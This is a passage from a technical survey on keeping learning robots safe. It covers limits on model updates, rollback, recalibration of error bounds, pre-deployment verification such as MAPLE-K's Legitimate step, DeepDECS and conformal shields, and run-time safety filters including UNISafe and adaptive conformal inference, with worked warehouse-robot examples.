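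A second safeguard limits how much an update can change the model. The factor λ in the coefficient method does this gradually, and engineers can add a hard limit. A limit on the output is easier to justify than one on the weights, because a small change in one weight can have a large effect. For example, engineers might let an update lower the estimate of μ on any floor by any amount but raise it by at most 0.05. The robot can then become more cautious immediately but less cautious only in small steps. The limit must apply to the total change since the last fully tested version. Otherwise, four updates of 0.05 each could raise an estimate from 0.2 to 0.4.

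The third safeguard is rollback, which means returning to the previous version if the new one performs badly. The software has to save everything that belongs together, including the weights, error margins and detection thresholds. In Domberg and Schildbach's method, it would have to restore the world model and the policy together, because the policy was trained inside that world model. *RDumb* gives some support for routine resets, because resetting the network to its original state at regular intervals matched or beat the more elaborate methods.

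Rollback helps only if the old version still suits the robot and its surroundings. The pre-2018 model of *Gunnerus* is unsafe for the longer ship, and a friction network from before an oil spill is unsafe on the oil. In such cases the robot needs a cautious mode that depends on neither version, such as a low fixed speed. Rollback also leaves the recorded data in place, so if the update failed because measurements were faulty or an attacker had tampered with them, the next update will fail in the same way unless the software removes them.

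### Recalibrating the error bounds

An update invalidates every error bound derived from the old network, including the friction network's margin of 0.08 from split conformal prediction. If the robot has kept the sensor data from the 99 calibration stops, it can run the new network on them and calculate how much it overestimates friction at each one, without braking again. This works only if the update did not train on those stops and the robot and the floors have not changed since.

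After a real change, such as new tyres, the robot has to make new stops and divide them between updating the model and calibrating the margin. For example, it might make 60 stops and use 40 for the update and 20 for calibration. For 90% coverage, the margin is then the 19th smallest of the 20 overestimates. If the robot used all 60 for both purposes, the margin would usually be too small, because a network fits the data it trained on better than new data. A finite 90% bound requires at least nine calibration stops. Until the robot has them, it can drive at 1.41 m/s, as it would on a floor with a μ of 0.2, if the engineers have reason to rule out a more slippery floor.

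The other numbers that depend on the network's outputs also need a new value or a new check: the factor that corrects an ensemble's spread, the obstacle probability at which the planner slows down, and the residual that triggers the next update. For example, after a camera network is updated by entropy minimisation, a 5% obstacle probability may indicate the same risk as 40% did before, and a planner that still uses a threshold of 10% will not slow the robot down.

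## Checking a change before the robot adopts it

A new friction network can predict held-out stops better than the old one and still make the robot less safe. Whether its remaining errors cause an accident depends on how fast the planner lets the robot drive, where people walk, and what the robot does when it is unsure. A person or system therefore has to finish checking the whole adapted robot before Execute writes the change into the controller.

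### The Legitimate step and the trustworthiness checker

The RoboSAPIENS project adds such a check to the MAPE-K loop and calls the result MAPLE-K, with an L for the Legitimate step between Plan and Execute. Suppose the warehouse robot has relearned μ for aisle 7, and the Plan step proposes raising the speed cap there from 1.4 to 2 m/s. The Legitimate step receives the proposal, the current environment model and the requirements, such as stopping within 0.6 m wherever people walk. It tests whether the changed robot would still do its job safely. It can run the change in a digital twin (a simulation that the software updates to match the real robot), calculate failure probabilities from a formal model, or trigger an experiment on the robot itself. If the proposal fails, the loop returns to Plan.

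The designers put a second component, the trustworthiness checker, between the loop and the robot's controller. The loop's commands must pass through it, at least when they are meant to reduce uncertainty, as with a test brake or a ship's zig-zag run. The checker monitors elementary rules that must hold regardless of the loop's output, such as a minimum distance to other vessels. It must also confirm that the Legitimate step was properly carried out, for which it could use records of earlier exchanges, models of the robot, or a certificate attached to each verified change.

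The designers wanted both because the Legitimate step can work correctly and still rely on a false assumption. If the stored μ for aisle 7 is 0.4 but the floor is covered in oil, the simulated robot will stop within 0.51 m every time, and the step will approve the higher cap. A rule that forbids test brakes with less than 2.04 m of clear floor does not depend on the stored value. The rule has to use separate sensor data, though, because a checker that looked up the same μ would repeat the mistake. A few simple rules could not replace the Legitimate step, because they cannot judge something as complicated as a new schedule for a fleet of robots.

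Much of this is still a proposal. The project plans a first demonstration on a TurtleBot 4, a small research robot, which should learn to cope with floors that drain its battery faster and with a partly covered laser scanner. If the laptop robot failed to remove a screw, the Legitimate step would simulate a change of tool or force. The project's results from 2025 and 2026 described below concern tools for testing robots and their detectors, not a complete loop with its checker. Other research groups have worked on the calculations that a Legitimate step would need.

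### From a confusion matrix to a controller

Engineers cannot easily write a formal model of everything a camera might record, so several methods represent the network by its measured error rates. A confusion matrix counts, for each true class, how often the network outputs each label. Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives transition probabilities for a Markov model of the robot, similar to the one PARLEY uses. A model checker can then calculate how likely the robot is to have an accident.

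DeepDECS, which Radu Calinescu and colleagues published in 2024, uses such a model to design the controller. The robot runs one or more extra checks on each input, for example whether the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. Engineers measure a separate confusion matrix for each possible result of these checks, so the controller can respond differently to the same label depending on the result.

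Suppose a path is occupied in 20% of decisions, and the detector misses 5% of obstacles. A robot that moves whenever the detector reports a free path will move into an occupied path in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of decisions. Suppose a check is added that passes 80% of inputs, regardless of whether the path is occupied, and the detector misses only 1% of obstacles on those inputs. Its miss rate on the other 20% must then be 21%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. If the robot waits whenever an input fails the check, it will move into an occupied path in only 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.16% of decisions.

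The check makes the robot wait more often. If the detector raises no false alarms, the share of decisions in which the robot goes falls from 81% to 64%. As a compromise, the robot could still go with probability c when the check fails but the detector reports a free path. It would then go in 64.16% + 16.84% × c of decisions, and go unsafely in 0.16% + 0.84% × c. If the delivery schedule allows an average of 1.4 decisions per passage, the robot must go in at least 71.4% of decisions, so c must be at least 0.43.

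| When the check fails | Decisions with a go | Unsafe goes | Decisions per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go anyway (c = 1) | 81.0% | 1.00% | 1.23 |
| Go sometimes (c = 0.43) | 71.4% | 0.52% | 1.40 |
| Always wait (c = 0) | 64.2% | 0.16% | 1.56 |

DeepDECS automates this kind of search for robots with more states and checks. The last column assumes that each decision after a wait is independent of the previous one. In practice, if a reflection on a wet floor fails the check now, it will probably fail again a second later, and the robot may wait until someone mops the floor.

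### Repeating the calculation when the data change

DeepDECS relies on the confusion matrix measured before deployment, which may not hold in the robot's later surroundings. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) extends it with SADeepDECS, which measures the matrix again during operation and calculates a new controller. The simulated robot moves across a grid. On each move there is an 80% chance that another robot is nearby, and a 25% chance that a nearby robot would hit it. A network predicts whether a collision will happen, and the controller either moves the robot or makes it wait. At least 90% of moves must end without a collision, and a move must take no more than 15 seconds on average.

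In the worked example, the network at first misses 10 of 210 collisions and raises 290 false alarms in 2,290 harmless cases. The model checker PRISM calculates that 93.5% of moves will be safe, at 11.9 seconds each. After the surroundings change, the network misses 1,200 of 1,300 collisions, and the same controller is safe in only 78.8% of moves. A robot that had no detector and always moved would collide in 0.80 × 0.25 = 20% of moves, so using the outdated network is slightly worse than using no detector.

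At regular intervals, SADeepDECS tests the network on the latest 1,000 inputs. If accuracy is below 90%, or the robot has violated the safety or time limit, a second copy of the software starts a repair while the first keeps driving the robot. The second copy retrains the network on earlier data and on inputs the old network got wrong. If the new network reaches 80% accuracy on test data, the second copy measures a new confusion matrix, uses PRISM to evaluate a range of controllers, picks the safest one within the time limit, and takes over.

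Fan and Lin trained the first network on a tiny region of the possible inputs, then simulated about 150,000 steps. In one experiment the inputs came from the whole range, and in the other they came from a region that drifted.

| Inputs | Method | Accuracy | Safe moves | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | SADeepDECS | 85.9% | 90.5% | 11.9 s |
| Whole range | No repair | 68.6% | 78.6% | 11.8 s |
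| Whole range | Random guessing | 50.1% | 81.2% | 14.3 s |
| Drifting | SADeepDECS | 80.2% | 91.3% | 12.0 s |
| Drifting | No repair | 70.6% | 82.5% | 11.8 s |
| Drifting | Random guessing | 50.0% | 84.1% | 14.4 s |

The repairs roughly halved the collisions and added almost no time. But the requirement is weak, because even with 90.5% of moves safe, the chance of ten moves in a row without a collision is only 37%. The average accuracy also stayed below the 90% threshold for triggering a repair, so the software was probably retraining for much of the test. This is partly by design, because a new network with 80% accuracy passes the check and can trigger the next repair immediately.

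The new confusion matrix would also be harder to measure on a real robot. If the robot waits, it does not learn whether moving would have caused a collision. SADeepDECS also adds the old network's mistakes to the data for the matrix, so the data are not a random sample of what the robot encounters. The error rates in the new Markov model may therefore be too high or too low.

### Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates

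Even with a random sample, a measured error rate is only an estimate. For 10 misses in 210 cases, the measured rate is 4.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 9%. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, put the whole interval into the Markov model. Their example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle detected by a neural network.

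1. Engineers divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, for example of 5 m, and count how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
2. They calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin. To be 95% confident that the intervals for 40 bins are all correct, they need 99.875% confidence for each, because the 40 chances of error can add up to 5%.
3. They widen each interval, because the detection rate also changes within a bin. A logistic curve fitted to all the data provides an estimate of this change.

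The model checker then finds the lowest and highest probability of a safe stop that these intervals permit. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these two values with the chosen confidence. The proof assumes that the model of the car and its controller covers everything they can do, and that the fitted curve does not understate the change within a bin. They report that the assumption about the curve largely held in their tests, but leave a theoretical study of it for later.

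The Markov model also treats each detection as a new random draw that depends only on the car's current state. Suppose a network misses 10% of obstacles at some distance. The chance of missing an obstacle in three images in a row is 0.1% if the misses are independent, but up to 10% if the network always misses the same unusual obstacles. Wider intervals for single images do not correct this.

The researchers tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 approaches at 6 m/s, then ran 500 braking tests from 20 m/s, starting 50 m from the obstacle. The car crashed in 330 of the braking tests. At every bin width, the calculated bounds contained the safety rate measured in the braking tests. An older type of model, with a single detection rate for each bin, gave the wrong safety rate at every width. The obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius,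 so the test shows that the calculation works for familiar obstacles, but not whether it works for unfamiliar ones.

The drawback of this method is that its bounds are wide. Large bins need more widening in the third step, while small bins contain less data and so start with wider confidence intervals. The method does not slow the robot down directly, but the Legitimate step would have to use the lower bound. If the requirement is 99% and the bounds are 97% and 99.9%, it must reject a change that may well be safe.

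### Permitting only actions that suit every likely state

A robot can also use its perception errors to restrict what it does. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) does this with a shield, which lists the permitted actions for each state. It can act as a safety filter while the robot runs, but engineers can also calculate beforehand how safe the shielded robot would be.

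The example is a simulated TurtleBot that uses a camera to follow the centre line of an airport taxiway. Its model has 15 states, one for each combination of five positions across the taxiway and three headings. The researchers first build a shield for a robot that always knows its state. For each state and action, PRISM calculates the lowest probability of failing within five steps, where failing means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most λ.

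Split conformal prediction then turns the network's single estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robot can take only actions that the shield permits in every state in the set. If the set includes a position near the left edge and one near the right edge, the shield may rule out turning either way.

The guarantees are narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract promises safety at run time despite perception errors, but the body of the paper leaves the proof of this to future work. The difficulty is that the calibration images do not come from the shielded robot, which chooses its own path and so may record different ones. What Scarbro and colleagues do prove concerns a robot with perfect perception. If it starts in a safe state and always has a permitted action, its probability of failing within n steps is at most

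1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1, the strictest value in the experiments, this bound rises to 65% after 10 steps and 96% after 30. To keep it below 1% for 30 steps, λ would have to be about 0.0003.

The researchers used a Markov model with measured error rates to calculate results for the robot with imperfect perception. The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure compared with a shield that relies on the network's single estimate, but the robot more often became stuck, with no permitted action left. With 95% sets, it got stuck rarely enough that it still completed more missions than with the single-estimate shield. With 99% and 99.5% sets, it was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer. Part of the drop in failures at these two settings came from robots stopping early. Getting stuck is less of a problem for a warehouse robot, which can usually stop and call for help,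 than for a ship in a current, which cannot.

Conservative perception models give a proven bound for a fixed robot but don't improve the robot's behaviour. A conformal shield does improve it, but has no proof that covers the whole robot. Engineers could in principle combine the two by building the shield first and then calculating conservative bounds for the shielded robot.

### Simulating people who get in the way

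Neither of these formal models includes people walking around. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes RVSG, a tool that the researchers built with PAL Robotics to test robots in simulations that include them.

The researchers start with a labelled map of the simulated building and a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from people. A language model that can process images writes a scene likely to violate the requirement, for example one with workers sorting packages near the robot's route, and turns the scene into walking paths for the people in it. The simulator runs the scene, and RVSG feeds the recorded distances back to the language model, which uses them to write a harder or more varied scene.

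With PAL's latest mobile robot, RVSG was more effective than a baseline method at producing scenes in which the robot violated the requirements, and the robot's behaviour varied more from run to run. The researchers want to use such scenes in the Legitimate step, but so far they have tested only the robot's ordinary navigation, without an adaptation loop. A person also has to review the tool's description of each building, so engineers would have to prepare the scenes before the robot needs them.

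### Testing the tests

An adapted robot that passes every test may be safe, or the tests may be too easy. To tell which, software engineers use mutation analysis, in which they insert faults on purpose and count how many the tests reveal. *UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also within RoboSAPIENS, applies this to the detection networks of three robots: the sticker-removing robot, a second robot that works on laptops and locates screws, and PAL's TIAGo Pro, which detects faces.

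The software inserts faults using dropout. In one version it switches off random single units, at nine rates from 10% to 50%. In the other it switches off whole blocks of neighbouring units, in 45 combinations of rate and block size. The researchers then compare each faulty network's output with the original network's output.

The traditional score counts a fault as found if at least one image in the test set gives a significantly different result. Nearly every set of images achieved a perfect or near-perfect score, so the score could rarely tell a good set from a poor one. Lu and colleagues therefore count single objects. One of their scores is the share of objects that the original network detects but the faulty ones miss. For the sticker robot, it came out as follows:

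| Detector | Institute's photographs | DALL-E 3 images | Stable Diffusion 3 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN v2 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| RetinaNet | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| RetinaNet v2 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| SSD300 | 27.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

For the first four detectors, the Stable Diffusion images revealed the most faults and the institute's own photographs revealed few. For SSD300, the order was reversed. A set of images that works well for testing one network may therefore be poor for testing its replacement, so the tests need to be reassessed when a robot changes its network.

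The other two robots showed similar differences. The screw detector's faulty versions missed 0.6% of objects in 125 images with unusual exposure and none in 25 images with normal lighting. Faulty versions of the larger of two face detectors missed 50% of faces in pictures with one to three faces, but 19% in pictures with ten or more. The researchers conclude that pictures with few faces reveal faults better. But these figures are percentages, so a crowded picture can still contain more missed faces than a picture of two people.

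It is less clear that a high score means a useful test. Under single-unit dropout, the missed-object score rose with the dropout rate for all eight detectors, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 1. This is almost inevitable, because switching off more units changes more outputs. Some uncertainty-based scores fell as dropout increased, with a correlation of −1 for both face detectors. The study used still images and did not compare the scores with failures of real robots. A test set full of blurred images could score well, because any disturbance changes the results on such images, but still not include the dark pallet that the robot is going to hit.

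### Changes the simulator lacks, and the time a check takes

A robot adapts because something differs from what its models predicted, and a simulator built from the same models may not include that difference. If the simulator omits the oil in aisle 7, more simulated runs will only repeat the wrong answer.

Before relying on a simulation, the software can test for this by replaying the commands from the stop that triggered the adaptation and comparing the simulated stopping distance with the real one. If the real robot needed 2.04 m to stop and the simulated one stops within 0.51 m, the simulation is not a valid test of a new speed cap. The Legitimate step can also test a range of conditions instead of only the most likely one. If μ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the highest speed from which the robot can always stop within 0.6 m is 1.08 m/s. Testing a range protects the robot against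 a wrong estimate of friction, but not against a problem that nobody thought to include, such as a loose wheel.

Speed is the other difficulty. Model checking the taxiway robot over 30 steps took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds, but that model has only 15 states. A shield for sets of states has to cover up to 32,767 sets, so Scarbro and colleagues suggest calculating entries only for those that occur in operation. Simulation takes much longer. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, the software needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. At a minute each, these runs would take 500 hours on one computer, or five hours on a hundred.

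Meanwhile the robot has to stop or keep operating with settings that the loop has already found unsuitable. Engineers can shorten the wait by approving some cautious changes in advance, such as a gradual reduction in speed, and reserving the full check for changes that reduce a safety margin. The floor may still have changed by the time the check is finished. The Legitimate step should therefore record the conditions under which a change passed, and the robot should confirm that they still hold just before Execute applies the change. For the 2 m/s cap in aisle 7, the robot would have to measure μ again and find that it is still at least 0.34.

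## Overriding unsafe actions at run time

A speed cap that passes every check can become unsafe a second later, when the robot reaches spilled oil or someone steps out from behind a rack. Many robots therefore have a safety filter, a run-time component that replaces an action with a fallback when the original could make a failure unavoidable. The filter runs at every control step, often 10 or more times a second, so it can't run the long simulations used in the Legitimate step.

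### How a safety filter decides

1. The filter receives the nominal action, which is whatever the planner or a human operator wants the robot to do next.
2. It predicts the state that this action would lead to, and tests whether the robot could still avoid a failure from there.
3. If it could, the filter passes the action on. If not, it applies the fallback action, such as full braking.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 2 m/s on a wet floor with a μ of 0.2. It is 1.2 m from a pallet, and its filter runs every 0.1 s. The nominal action is to keep driving, but by the next check the robot would be 1.0 m from the pallet and would need 1.02 m to stop. The filter therefore brakes now, and the robot stops 18 cm short of the pallet.

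For more complicated robots, engineers can calculate the test with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Let ℓ(z) be the safety margin in state z, which is negative if a failure has already happened. In the example, it is the distance to the pallet. The method then looks for a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

where z′ is the state that follows z after action a. V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it always takes the safest available action. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. At 1.0 m from the pallet, ℓ is still 1.0 m but V is −0.02 m. Because the formula takes a minimum instead of adding up rewards, reaching the goal later cannot make up for a collision on the way. The fallback action is the one with the highest V(z′).

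Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) state in *SHARP* that if the fallback keeps the robot within a set of safe states, such a filter does too, whatever the planner proposes. Engineers can therefore use a learned planner without proving anything about it. But the filter needs an accurate model of how the robot moves. If the model's friction coefficient μ for the wet floor is too high, at 0.4, the filter starts braking only 0.6 m from the pallet, and the robot hits the pallet at 1.3 m/s.

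### Latent safety filters

Engineers can calculate V exactly only if a few numbers describe the state. They also need a formula for ℓ, and nobody can write one for a failure such as spilling the contents of an open bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) avoids both problems by calculating V inside a latent world model. The model compresses camera images into a short vector, which becomes the state z. A classifier trained on images labelled "safe" or "failed" supplies ℓ. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates V and the fallback policy, so the robot doesn't have to fail again in the real world to learn them.

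In one simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push the red blocks but not topple them. In a recording of a failed attempt, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen over. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced the share of attempts in which a red block fell over from 36% to 20%, and raised the share of successful lifts from 64% to 80%.

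The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets. They deliberately trained one policy to lift the bag by its closed end, and the filter reduced the number of attempts with a spill by about 64%, based on 15 attempts per condition. The training data included 150 recordings of spills. Spilling sweets to collect data is acceptable, but engineers who want a filter to recognise a robot hitting a person would have to use dummies or simulation.

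Nakamura and colleagues stress that the robot is guaranteed to avoid failure only "in its representation of the world". In a situation it was not trained on, a world model may predict a familiar outcome that is wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that is missing from the training data. The world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe position outside the area, so the action looks safe.

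The recursion makes such errors worse because it takes the maximum over all actions, so a single action wrongly predicted to escape is enough to make V positive. Suppose all 20 of a robot's possible actions lead to failure, and the world model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting an escape for each one. The chance that at least one action looks like an escape is then 64%. Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the training data of a simulated car, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle.

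### UNISafe: treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues respond to the false escapes with UNISafe, a latent safety filter that also avoids states where the world model's predictions are unreliable. They train an ensemble of five or ten small networks, separate from the world model, to predict the next vector from the current vector z and the action a. Each network k outputs a normal distribution f_k, and the measure of epistemic uncertainty is

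u = H((1/K) Σ f_k) − (1/K) Σ H(f_k),

where H is a form of entropy and K is the number of networks. As with the mutual information of a label, subtracting the average entropy of the single networks removes the aleatory part and leaves their disagreement.

The measure has to include the action, because a false prediction, like the car's jump to safety, can resemble the training data. Checking only the predicted state would then miss the error. In a test with a simulated car, a detector that estimated how common the predicted state was in the training data kept the car safe in 64% of runs. The detector kept it safe in 77% of runs when it assessed the current state and action together, and the ensemble did so in 97%.

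Split conformal prediction sets the threshold ε for u. For the main simulated task, the researchers found the level of disagreement that only 5% of steps exceeded in each of 100 calibration recordings, then set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. In a new recording made under the same conditions, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of steps exceed ε. This limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar state, because the calibration recordings contain none.

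The safety margin then becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. It is negative if the robot has failed or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. Since V is calculated from this margin, the filter steers away early enough to avoid unfamiliar states as well as known failures. If even the fallback action exceeds the threshold, an extended version stops the robot so that a person can take over.

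The main simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions, with the same learned policy proposing the actions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Latent filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
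| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

With UNISafe, one attempt in five failed, half as many as with no filter. The version in the last row, which does not separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty, failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. Two other filters, which were trained to rate unfamiliar actions as less safe but did not measure uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41% of attempts.

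The researchers also varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks and tried a second policy, trained by imitation. With that policy on the harder blocks, 58% of attempts failed without a filter, 62% with the ordinary latent filter and 31% with UNISafe. A filter with an overoptimistic V can therefore be slightly worse than none, perhaps because it also uses V to choose the fallback.

The researchers tested the filters on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower. They replayed 50 command sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. Because all the sequences had previously failed, the test shows that UNISafe prevents failures but not how often it would interrupt a good player. The paper's only evidence on interruptions is examples in which a human operator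 could still move blocks freely.

The gain also depends on how much the training data leaves out. In the car test, where the true V can be calculated, Seo and colleagues measured how accurately each filter classified safe and unsafe states, averaged over the two groups. With 1,000 careful recordings and no random ones, the ordinary filter scored 50%, no better than chance, and UNISafe scored 84%. With 500 random recordings added, some with collisions, both scored 97%.

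### Adjusting a bound after every prediction

UNISafe would treat spilled oil as familiar, because the five friction networks all predict the same wrong value there. A filter can instead use the prediction errors the robot has already made.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, provide the statistical tool. Split conformal prediction chooses one margin from past errors, for example the one that 90% of them do not exceed. Adaptive conformal inference changes this percentage after each prediction. It sets the margin so that a share α(t) of the recorded errors exceeds it, then applies

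α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)),

where α is the target rate of violations, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the true value violated the bound and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and a γ of 0.05, each violation lowers α(t) by 0.045, which widens the margin. Each success raises it by 0.005, which narrows the margin. The two balance when one bound in ten fails.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. When α(t) falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite, so the next bound cannot fail. This keeps α(t) between −γ and 1 + γ, which in turn limits how many violations there can have been. After T predictions, the average violation rate differs from α by at most

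(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (Tγ).

With the numbers above, this is 19/T. After 1,000 predictions, at most 11.9% of the bounds have failed. After 100, it could be 29%.

This guarantee covers only the average, so many bounds can fail just after a sudden change. Suppose the warehouse robot moves onto oil and its errors become larger than any it has recorded. The first three bounds fail, and α(t) falls from 0.10 to −0.035. The margin is then infinite, so the robot has no usable lower bound on friction. After seven more stops, α(t) returns to zero, the margin becomes finite, and the next bound fails. If this continued, the robot would meet its 10% target without ever having a useful bound, because one bound in ten would fail and the other nine would have infinite margins. Gibbs and Candès therefore also update the record of past errors.

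A larger γ shortens the run of failures but makes the margin fluctuate more. With the γ of 0.005 from Gibbs and Candès's experiments, α(t) would fall below zero only after 23 violations. In their tests on share prices, the method kept coverage near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed percentage failed badly. But they averaged this coverage over 500 trading days, and a robot can have an accident within a second. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds on coverage over shorter periods, and *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method uses past errors so that it recovers sooner.

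### A filter that responds to its own prediction errors

Adaptive conformal inference needs the true value after each prediction, and a world model gets it with the next camera image. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use this to widen a latent filter's safety margin. At each step, their filter

1. compares the vector that the world model predicted with the one it calculates from the new image, and records the distance between them as the error
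2. applies adaptive conformal inference to the recorded errors to get a radius
3. predicts the vector that would follow the nominal action, and searches within that radius of it for the state with the lowest V
4. applies the fallback action if this lowest V is below a threshold.

When predictions have been accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary latent filter. A fixed upper limit, set from calibration recordings, keeps the radius from growing so large that the filter becomes too cautious. The radius starts at this limit, so the filter is most cautious before it has collected any prediction errors. Even below the limit, the search may include physically impossible states.

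In Cao and Bansal's first test, which is close to the oil problem, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. With UNISafe, disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car hit an obstacle. The car also crashed with ACoFi, the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which applies the same update rule to a different error. ACoFi checks whether successive values of V are consistent with each other, but values learned from the same wrong world model can be consistent and still wrong. With Cao and Bansal's filter, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the fallback steered it away from the obstacle.

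They then simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures. When they added delayed images or a mismatched time step, the filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures. This was partly because UNISafe stalled, as it kept classing states as unfamiliar and returning control to the fallback.

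Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful command sequences with each filter in each of three conditions, for 480 runs in all. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ordinary latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the images were ten frames old, or about 0.7 s, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. Its extra search brings the time per step to about 40 ms, instead of 17 or 18 ms, which is within the 67 ms the arm allows.

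The statistical guarantee is weak, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments. With the settings used on the real arm, and a run of 100 steps, there is at least a 75% chance that the world model's error exceeds the radius in no more than 62% of steps. The guarantee does not cover accidents, and it assumes that the robot's runs resemble the calibration recordings. The filter can break this assumption, because its recovery actions may be missing from those recordings.

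Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive. It becomes more cautious only after the world model has made errors, and some dangers cause no errors until it is too late. The simulated car sped up as soon as it entered the slippery zone, but a warehouse robot that rolls onto oil at a constant speed may move exactly as predicted until it brakes. Braking briefly and gently along the way would reveal the oil earlier.

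### Safe actions that the filter refuses

A filter can prevent every accident by blocking every action, so a low failure rate means little unless we also know how many safe actions the filter blocked. It blocks some safe actions because the world model doesn't distinguish them from unsafe ones. Suppose the model compresses images of wet and dry concrete into the same vector. Driving at 2 m/s with 0.8 m of clear floor is safe on dry concrete and unsafe on wet, but the filter has to treat both cases alike. To never allow the unsafe case, it has to block the safe one too.

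Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group recorded steps with similar vectors and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe step must refuse at least this share of the safe steps. A filter that distinguishes cases within a cell can refuse fewer, so the overlap is mainly useful for comparing world models.

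They also calibrate their filters differently from UNISafe, using held-out examples of unsafe actions to set a threshold that limits the chance of accepting a new one. Accepting an unsafe action is the more dangerous error, but limiting that chance to 1% takes at least 99 unsafe examples, and the method does not limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. In a simulated navigation task where every filter had the same limit, a filter with its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. The alternatives were a classifier added to the finished world model and a world model trained partly on safety labels. A separate encoder can recover image information that the world model discards, but it is still limited to what the camera records.

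### Caution and learning

A filter that treats unfamiliar states as failures can also prevent a robot from learning about them. If the warehouse gets a new floor coating, the friction networks disagree about it, so the filter keeps the robot off it. The robot then collects no data there, so the networks continue to disagree and the filter keeps the robot off permanently. To reduce its uncertainty, the robot would have to go to exactly the places the filter blocks. Seo and colleagues suggest, as future work, using the ensemble's disagreement as a reward for exploration, although UNISafe uses it as a penalty.

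Where engineers know the worst plausible case, the filter can assume that case instead of banning the action, as with a test brake. If the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.1 on any floor in the building, the filter can allow the robot onto the new coating at 1 m/s whenever it has 0.51 m of clear floor to stop in, even if the networks disagree. As the robot gathers data, the networks disagree less, and the speed limit can rise after the usual checks. For dangers without a known worst case, such as the contents of an unfamiliar container, the robot instead needs supervised trials in a place where a failure does little harm.

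### When stopping is dangerous

The reachability test assumes that the fallback leads somewhere safe. Mootz and colleagues require the fallback to bring the robot into a set of states where it can remain indefinitely without a failure. Standing still is usually safe for a warehouse robot, but not in the path of a forklift. A ship that cuts its engines drifts with the current, so its fallback might be to hold position with its thrusters. A walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall. Even a fallback that ends in a safe state can be dangerous on the way, for example if hard braking throws a load off the robot. Engineers therefore have to choose and test a fallback for each situation.

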